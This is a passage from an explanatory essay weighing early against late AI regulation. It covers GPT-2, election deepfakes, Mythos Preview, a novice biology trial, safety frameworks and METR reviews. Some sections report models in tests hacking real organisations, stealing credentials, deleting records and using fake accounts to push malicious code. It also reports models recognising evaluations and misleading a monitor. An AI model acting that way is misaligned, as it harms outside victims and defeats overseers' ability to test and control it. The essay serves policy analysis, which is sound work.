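A lack of misuse during a restricted release could mean either that the danger was small or that the restriction worked. Later events help to separate the two explanations. From November 2019, anyone could download GPT-2, and in 2023 Meta openly released its much more powerful LLaMA models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that they had seen no evidence of anyone using such models to persuade voters on a large scale. For political misinformation, at least, the 2019 alarm was probably unneeded.

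The mistake also did little harm. Outside researchers had to wait up to nine months to study the full model, but the delay produced evidence that OpenAI used in its decision. It gave only limited protection, since other developers published larger models before it ended. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory that used staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice, because it had no precedents for handling high-stakes AI research and somebody had to create them.

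The GPT-2 case shows that an early warning can also fail by missing a way people will use the technology. When OpenAI summed up its concerns in November 2019, it discussed propaganda, spam and phishing, but not homework. People had more than three years' notice that machines would write convincing text, but schools were still unprepared when students used them for homework.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

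In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. Dozens of countries held elections that year, so Kapoor and Narayanan could compare the warning with what happened.

A review of all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. The most common honest use was campaigning, and in 19 of those 22 cases the AI seemed to be used to improve the material, for example by translating a candidate's speech. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters.

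They estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases. Campaigns and their supporters also used cheaper tricks, such as slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In one collection of misinformation about the American election, such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-made content.

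Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that political misinformation isn't limited by the supply of false content. People mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so extra material competes for the attention of the same partisans. They don't expect better technology to change this.

Their study is good evidence that deepfakes didn't flood the 2024 elections, but it can't show how many votes the deepfakes changed. The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, and a successful fake might escape notice. Another list, covering a slightly longer period, had 133 entries. The cost estimates also apply to one fake at a time, so they are less informative about an operation that produces thousands of different messages. The two researchers predicted before the elections that AI wouldn't cause a wave of misinformation, which makes the result more impressive but also gives them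 a stake in it. Kapoor was a writer and Narayanan a senior adviser for the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

Companies and governments did fairly little in response to the alarm, and what they did took little effort. In the last weeks of the American election, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about it. In the year's best-known deepfake, someone used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million under rules on automated calls that had existed for years, so no new AI law was needed.

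The study stops in 2024, so it can't show AI's effect on later elections, such as the American midterms of November 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument was about whether false content changes minds, so a rise in AI-made advertising wouldn't by itself refute it. A campaign might use AI to save money on a film crew, without intending to deceive anyone.

Still, we can only say that an alarm has been unneeded so far. The people who warned about deepfakes were wrong about 2024, but their warnings about the effect on voters may prove to be either wrong altogether or just too early.

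### Holding back Mythos Preview

In January 2025, Bengio judged the risks of AI hacking to be limited. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had more evidence of real attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was "a step up over previous frontier models", especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

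Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests, and its launch hadn't caused a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the answer differed for the two skills an attacker needs.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model could work out how to use a known flaw to break in. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Other comparisons used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

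The other skill is finding unknown flaws, and Epoch AI was unsure how much this had changed. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may reflect spending rather than a leap in skill. Project Glasswing brought a sudden increase in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

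So at least one dangerous skill did improve sharply, and Anthropic's own tests revealed it before release. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a timely warning that someone acted on. The warning worked because Anthropic ran the tests and chose to restrict its own product. A government that learned of the model from the April announcement would have had no part in either decision.

The restriction meant that organisations outside the programme temporarily had to defend themselves without the model, and small ones are the least able to pay for alternatives. Nobody can observe what would have happened after an open release in April, so whether the restriction was worth this disadvantage remains a matter of judgement. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such skills would force defenders to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

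### Tests that reached real companies

The hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 are a clearer case of late evidence. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. It found a fourth incident in August. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

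The tests were exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In each of the four incidents, a model attacked real systems. The damage included stolen access credentials, and in one case a model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records.

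The fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February. Nobody noticed it at the time, not even the company that ran the test, and Anthropic discovered it about seven months later. It is a real example of what Bengio had warned about in 2025, that decision-makers might not know whether a risk had already emerged.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed that everything was simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published that September after more analysis, also revised this explanation, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, editing the record to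 make the real setting more obvious changed the model's behaviour little, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had tested these models before release and seen milder versions of both problems, but its tests did not reveal behaviour this serious. None of the tests included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. One type of monitor the company tried afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to wrongly treat the environment as simulated.

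The incidents are less alarming in other respects. The models kept to the task they had been given, worked alone and didn't try to hide anything. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe, but Anthropic did that search itself, and the causes are still open to dispute. The company signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to its records and staff.

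Evidence about the models' recklessness came too late, but that was only partly to blame for the incidents. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolating a program instructed to attack something is an old and fairly inexpensive precaution, and there was reason to check that it worked even without knowing how an AI model would behave.

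### A trial with 153 novices

The main open question about biological weapons in 2025 was whether AI could help a beginner do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this question.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks representing the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged the results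 didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Almost nobody did, and AI made no significant difference.

| People who completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

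The result rests on five successes in one group and four in the other. Both the researchers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated both its benefit and how well the beginners would do without it.

The detailed results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

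With so few successes, the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The work was also easier than a real attempt because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants had only a short course in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for the models to examine. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

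AI appeared to help novices much more in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The study describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and the group's accuracy was about three and a half times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, both of which an attacker would need to do.

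The trial is evidence about whether developers needed the extra safeguards they put on new models in 2025, because it tested models from that period with the filters off. Judging by its results, those models would have given most beginners modest help at best. A supporter of the precautions could fairly reply that nobody knew this when the companies had to decide, and that an average result among 153 beginners isn't the right measure of a danger that might need only one capable person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

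The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial's last session. That is quick for a careful trial, but developers had already released newer models and have released many more since. The best evidence on the question therefore describes AI systems that people have largely stopped using. A government that wants such evidence about current models would have to keep paying for new trials, and each would probably be somewhat out of date when it finished.

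### Which cases bear on catastrophe?

Cheating, GPT-2 and election deepfakes are only analogies for a catastrophe, because their harms build up through many small, visible acts, and institutions can correct a mistake at the next exam or election. These cases show how slowly research follows a new technology, and how a warning can be right about a capability but wrong about its use. They provide almost no information about how likely someone is to start a pandemic with AI's help.

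The restriction of Mythos Preview and the laboratory trial are more relevant, because they concern skills that a dangerous attacker would need, though each covers only part of what an attack would require. The incidents at Anthropic are limited evidence about loss of control. Models did serious things that nobody had intended, and neither testing nor monitoring caught these actions at the time. But the models didn't resist anyone's control, and they had far fewer opportunities than researchers assume in the scenarios that worry them.

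Choosing cases whose outcome is already known can also support either conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan list alarms about AI misinformation from 2019, 2023 and 2024 that came to nothing, which makes the next alarm easier to dismiss. Bengio chose cheating as his example because it seemed to spread fast, and a fast-spreading harm makes waiting look reckless. A fairer test would start with a list of warnings recorded at the time, including the vague and forgotten ones, and check how many came true and by when. It would also need a list of harms that nobody had predicted. The cases here were not chosen that way, so counting them can't show how often evidence comes too late or early alarm is unneeded.

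Even a proper count of false alarms wouldn't settle what a government should do, because acting needlessly and failing to act can do very different amounts of harm. In the simple model with invented numbers, if there was no hope of a warning, acting was justified once the chance that the danger was real reached 5%. At 5%, a government could act on 19 false alarms for every real one and be no worse off than if it had always waited. A nine-month delay to GPT-2 could do little enough harm to make that many false alarms acceptable, but a long ban on a useful medical system probably wouldn't.

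## Can rules be designed to soften the dilemma?

Some rules take effect only when evidence of a danger appears, so a government can adopt them before it knows whether the danger is real. In the 2025 report, Bengio mentions two kinds of measure that "may reduce this dilemma". One triggers a safeguard chosen in advance when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

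These measures differ in what a developer may do when evidence is missing. Under a trigger, the developer can carry on until somebody finds a sign of danger, but if it must provide evidence of safety, it can't release a model until it has that evidence.

### Triggers

The usual form of trigger is an if-then commitment. A company chooses a capability that worries it, such as helping a beginner make a known virus. It decides which test results would show that a model has this capability, and which safeguards the model would then need, such as filters on dangerous questions and better protection against theft. The company tests each new model, and if the results show the capability, it adds the safeguards before going further.

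AI companies publish these commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025 and that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary.

Triggers are attractive because people who disagree about a danger can still agree on when a safeguard should apply. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help beginners make viruses should expect the safeguard never to apply, so they give up little by agreeing to it.

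The burden of proof falls on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, often a testing team at the company that wants to sell it. If the team's results are unclear, the company can carry on without adding safeguards. A company can reverse this with a small change in wording, by promising to add safeguards unless its tests rule out the danger. Developers took roughly this approach to the risk of biological weapons in 2025.

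### Evidence of safety before release

If the developer bears the burden of proof, it has to list the ways a new model could cause serious harm, gather evidence on each, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this argument a "safety case". A regulator or outside reviewer accepts it or sends it back, and the model can't be released if the evidence is unclear. Drug companies already work under a similar rule.

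Such a rule only works if someone can specify what counts as enough evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. A regulator who demanded proof that a model wouldn't undermine human control would in effect ban new models, while one who accepted whatever evidence companies had would mostly be checking that they had filed the required documents.

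Some evidence also becomes available only after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent still in testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this.

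### A full example: OpenAI's Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

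In August 2026, OpenAI's tests showed that its forthcoming model Astra had made significant progress in cybersecurity and autonomous programming, and the company classed it as Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of Astra's development, X-Risk Daily reported. Eleven days later, this time because of the Hugging Face attack, it said it would slow its model development more generally while it overhauled its research and training systems. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that OpenAI still planned a wide release. By mid-November, the company had released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

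The trigger worked in the sense that tests found a dangerous capability before release and OpenAI slowed down. The company also avoided slowing down before it had a specific reason to.

But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests, decided that a partial pause was enough, and chose when to resume. A partial pause could comply with the 2025 rule if OpenAI had already specified suitable safeguards, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had. The 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

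### When the result is 1.97 and the threshold is 2

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company thinks the danger may begin when progress is twice as fast as before AI started to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

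Anthropic was less certain in a version it kept private. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

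Better tests might have settled the question, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best ones had "saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). A company may have good reasons to update a threshold, but if it can do so alone, it can also change the threshold to avoid crossing it.

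A company can also change the "then" half of a commitment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop by itself if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, but it makes the promise less useful to a government deciding whether it can safely wait for more evidence.

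### The EU's Code of Practice

A law can take some of these decisions away from companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models. In July 2025, the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which explains one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show how it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

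The Code's safety chapter combines triggers with evidence of safety. A company that signs the Code has to define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, leaving a margin for uncertainty. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well. If the company can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, it shouldn't go ahead.

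The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, so unclear evidence should count against release. However, developers define what "acceptable" means and don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. An official who disagrees with a company's reasoning may have to object after people have started using the model.

The obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it's too early to judge how it will treat a company whose evidence is unclear.

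### The evaluation gap

All these rules depend on tests to detect danger. But according to the 2026 edition, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

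A dispute from October 2026 shows that better test results can be hard to interpret. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The test results look the same either way, but only better training would make the models safer in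 real use.

Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded this about the skills that matter most for speeding up AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

A safeguard may fail even when the test that triggers it works. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap in the company's protection against chemical and biological weapons for eleven months. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier, ai.rud.is reports.

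Such failures compound, as the earlier model with invented numbers shows. In that model, a government with a 90% chance of a timely warning should wait only if the risk is less than about 34% likely to be real. Suppose that a test detects the danger 90% of the time, the company acts on the result 80% of the time, and its safeguard is then ready in time 80% of the time. The whole process works about 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the government should wait only if the risk is less than about 11% likely to be real, even though the test is as good as before.

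### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report also assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, because its models had hacked outside organisations during tests.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would help them do harm unnoticed. It also claims that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

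On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined this argument. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers had two main reasons for this. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. With both alignment and monitoring in doubt, the models' limits were the best remaining reason to consider them safe.

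The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe won't last, because Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove the limits it relies on. It has to be made again for each new model, whereas a good safeguard might still work on a stronger one. If capabilities are also getting harder to measure, nobody may notice when the argument stops being true.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

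### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also adopt rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals of this kind, and the EU's Code and California's AI law both include some. Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people's health.

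Incident reporting only covers incidents that a company knows about. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised hacking covered about 141,000 test records but left out some that it should have included. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these while collecting records to share with METR, and they contained the January incident, which nobody had noticed. A duty to report would not have revealed that incident at the time, but preparing for an outside investigation eventually did.

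Whistleblower protection helps when someone inside a company has noticed a problem that managers haven't reported. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. This protection could be especially useful when a result is close to a threshold, because an employee may know that colleagues disagreed about it. It can't help with a danger that no employee has noticed.

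Outside testers can look for dangers that companies have missed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the article.

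Giving testers access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence is least clear. Governments can also withhold information. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced AI.

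*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A public agency with a legal right of access would solve the problem of authority, but it would still have to find enough experts without such ties.

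### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants Congress to make some of these practices compulsory. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
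- Speed limits would stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could pace the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

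The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but a waiting period between models would also hurt Anthropic a lot, since few companies have stronger models to hold back.

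Calvin had criticised Anthropic in October for being too weak on regulation. An earlier leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. Amodei's November essay gives the government a larger role, but how much the government could do would depend on the details of a law.

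Congress may not pass any such rules soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation has largely stalled, and that a bill could advance once Democrats take control in January, though the White House might resist it.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators time to run many computer-based tests, but some of the most useful evidence would take longer. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, would have finished in that time, but its results would not yet have been released.

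### Which premises do the measures weaken?

Each measure weakens a different premise of the dilemma.

| Measure | Premise it weakens | Premise it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Acting early has real costs, because the safeguard applies only after a sign of danger | Evidence arrives slowly |
| Evidence of safety before release | Acting late may fail, because the public doesn't yet have the model | Acting early has real costs, because safe models face delays too |
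| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside testing | Evidence arrives slowly | Acting late may fail, because the evidence may describe harm that has already happened |
| Waiting periods between models | The harm can arrive quickly | Acting early has real costs, because everyone waits longer for the benefits |

All of them also weaken the premise that a government must either impose full restrictions now or simply wait, since each is a third option.

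Combining measures can help more than adopting one alone. An if-then commitment is much more useful if outside testers can check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Those testers need enough time to finish before a stronger model replaces the one they are testing. The combination works best for dangers such as hacking, where a tester can see whether an attack succeeds. It works worst for an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because testers with full access and plenty of time could still get a reassuring result.

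## Does the framing favour delay or early regulation?

Some critics worry that talk of weak evidence gives governments an excuse to do nothing about AI, while others worry that it gives them an excuse to regulate dangers that may not exist. People from both groups worked on both editions of the report. Stephen Casper, who fears delay, was a writer, as were Sayash Kapoor, who fears rules based on speculation, and Rishi Bommasani, whose position is somewhere between theirs. Kapoor's frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

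Most of what these researchers have published on the subject isn't about the report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, criticises a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy" and cites Bengio's work in support. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly attack forecasts of human extinction, which neither edition of the report gives. Bommasani and his co-authors do discuss the dilemma by name and accept it.

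Direct criticism is harder to find. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, credits the project with accomplishing a lot in a short time, but it assesses the interim stage, before the dilemma was named. In an online debate about AI risk, one critic objected that Bengio seriously considers acting on insufficient evidence, which the critic thought nobody should advocate. Another participant replied that limited evidence isn't the same as no evidence.

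That answer is right about the text, which contrasts limited evidence with stronger evidence. But the critic has a point too, because Bengio never says how much evidence is too little. Almost any danger someone can describe would therefore fit the warning about waiting.

### Asking for evidence as a way to wait

Several people made the call for evidence that worries Casper in 2024. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Seven of the 17 also contributed to Bengio's 2025 report. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's "marginal risk",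 meaning the risk it adds beyond that of older computer systems.

Casper and his co-authors argue that a very high standard of evidence, though they don't object to evidence itself, can make evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and may not share it unless a rule requires them to. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

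They also think the evidence that does come out is skewed, for several reasons:

- Some harms are hard to measure. A developer can train a model not to insult a group of people, and can check the result fairly easily, but the model may still describe that group in subtly biased ways.
- Some disasters have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, which made safety warnings easier to ignore.
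- Researchers tend to study what they notice. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, and may miss problems of caste or language in India.
- AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers.

Casper's argument is convincing about neglected harms, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence would be alarming. Companies can also gain from making their models sound powerful, and some researchers suspected OpenAI of doing this when it held back GPT-2. Narayanan and Kapoor see the opposite bias among forecasters, since people who go into AI research usually already believe that AI will change the world. Both complaints could be right, because Casper's is mostly about published research and theirs is about expert opinion.

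### The tobacco comparison

Casper and his co-authors compare today's calls for evidence with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They print three similar-sounding statements that ask for more evidence before acting, and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. The statements come from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about AI by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress. Casper and his co-authors also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign and later regretted it. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

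But the tobacco case was different, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to wait for evidence it already had. Lofgren and her colleagues were correct that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced AI, and Bengio's report cites no mass-casualty attack either. The tobacco case shows that an industry can keep asking for proof that already exists, but it is a poor guide to what a government should do before there is proof.

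The comparison works better for information asymmetry. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports had predicted severe harm, and AI developers also know things about their products that outsiders don't. The cases also differ here, because some AI companies publish alarming results about their own models, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress to make outside testing compulsory. But companies that volunteer information can still choose what to leave out.

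The ozone layer, which Casper and his co-authors mention near the end of their paper, is a closer match. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts prediction and modelling as evidence, alongside observed harm. However, the ozone prediction came from chemistry that scientists could test in a laboratory, and nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI system might escape human control.

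Casper's paper also says that five of the 17 authors failed to disclose ties to industry. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. The group added a general note about unlisted affiliations in October 2024 and named the affiliations in later work. Two of the five, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux, were also senior advisers to Bengio's 2025 report. These ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

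### Fifteen rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper et al., distinguishes between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must show nutrition facts is about process. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argues that it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly.

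"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process goals. Most would require developers to document things such as their risk assessments, their security, the computing power they use, and how they would shut a model down. The rest include creating a national AI institute, labelling AI-made content, protecting whistleblowers, and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

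Without a duty to document dangers, companies may never produce the evidence that a government is waiting for. They have a reason not to write things down, since lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit.

Casper and his co-authors then checked seven jurisdictions against the list, as of February 2025. The table adds up their ratings.

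| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
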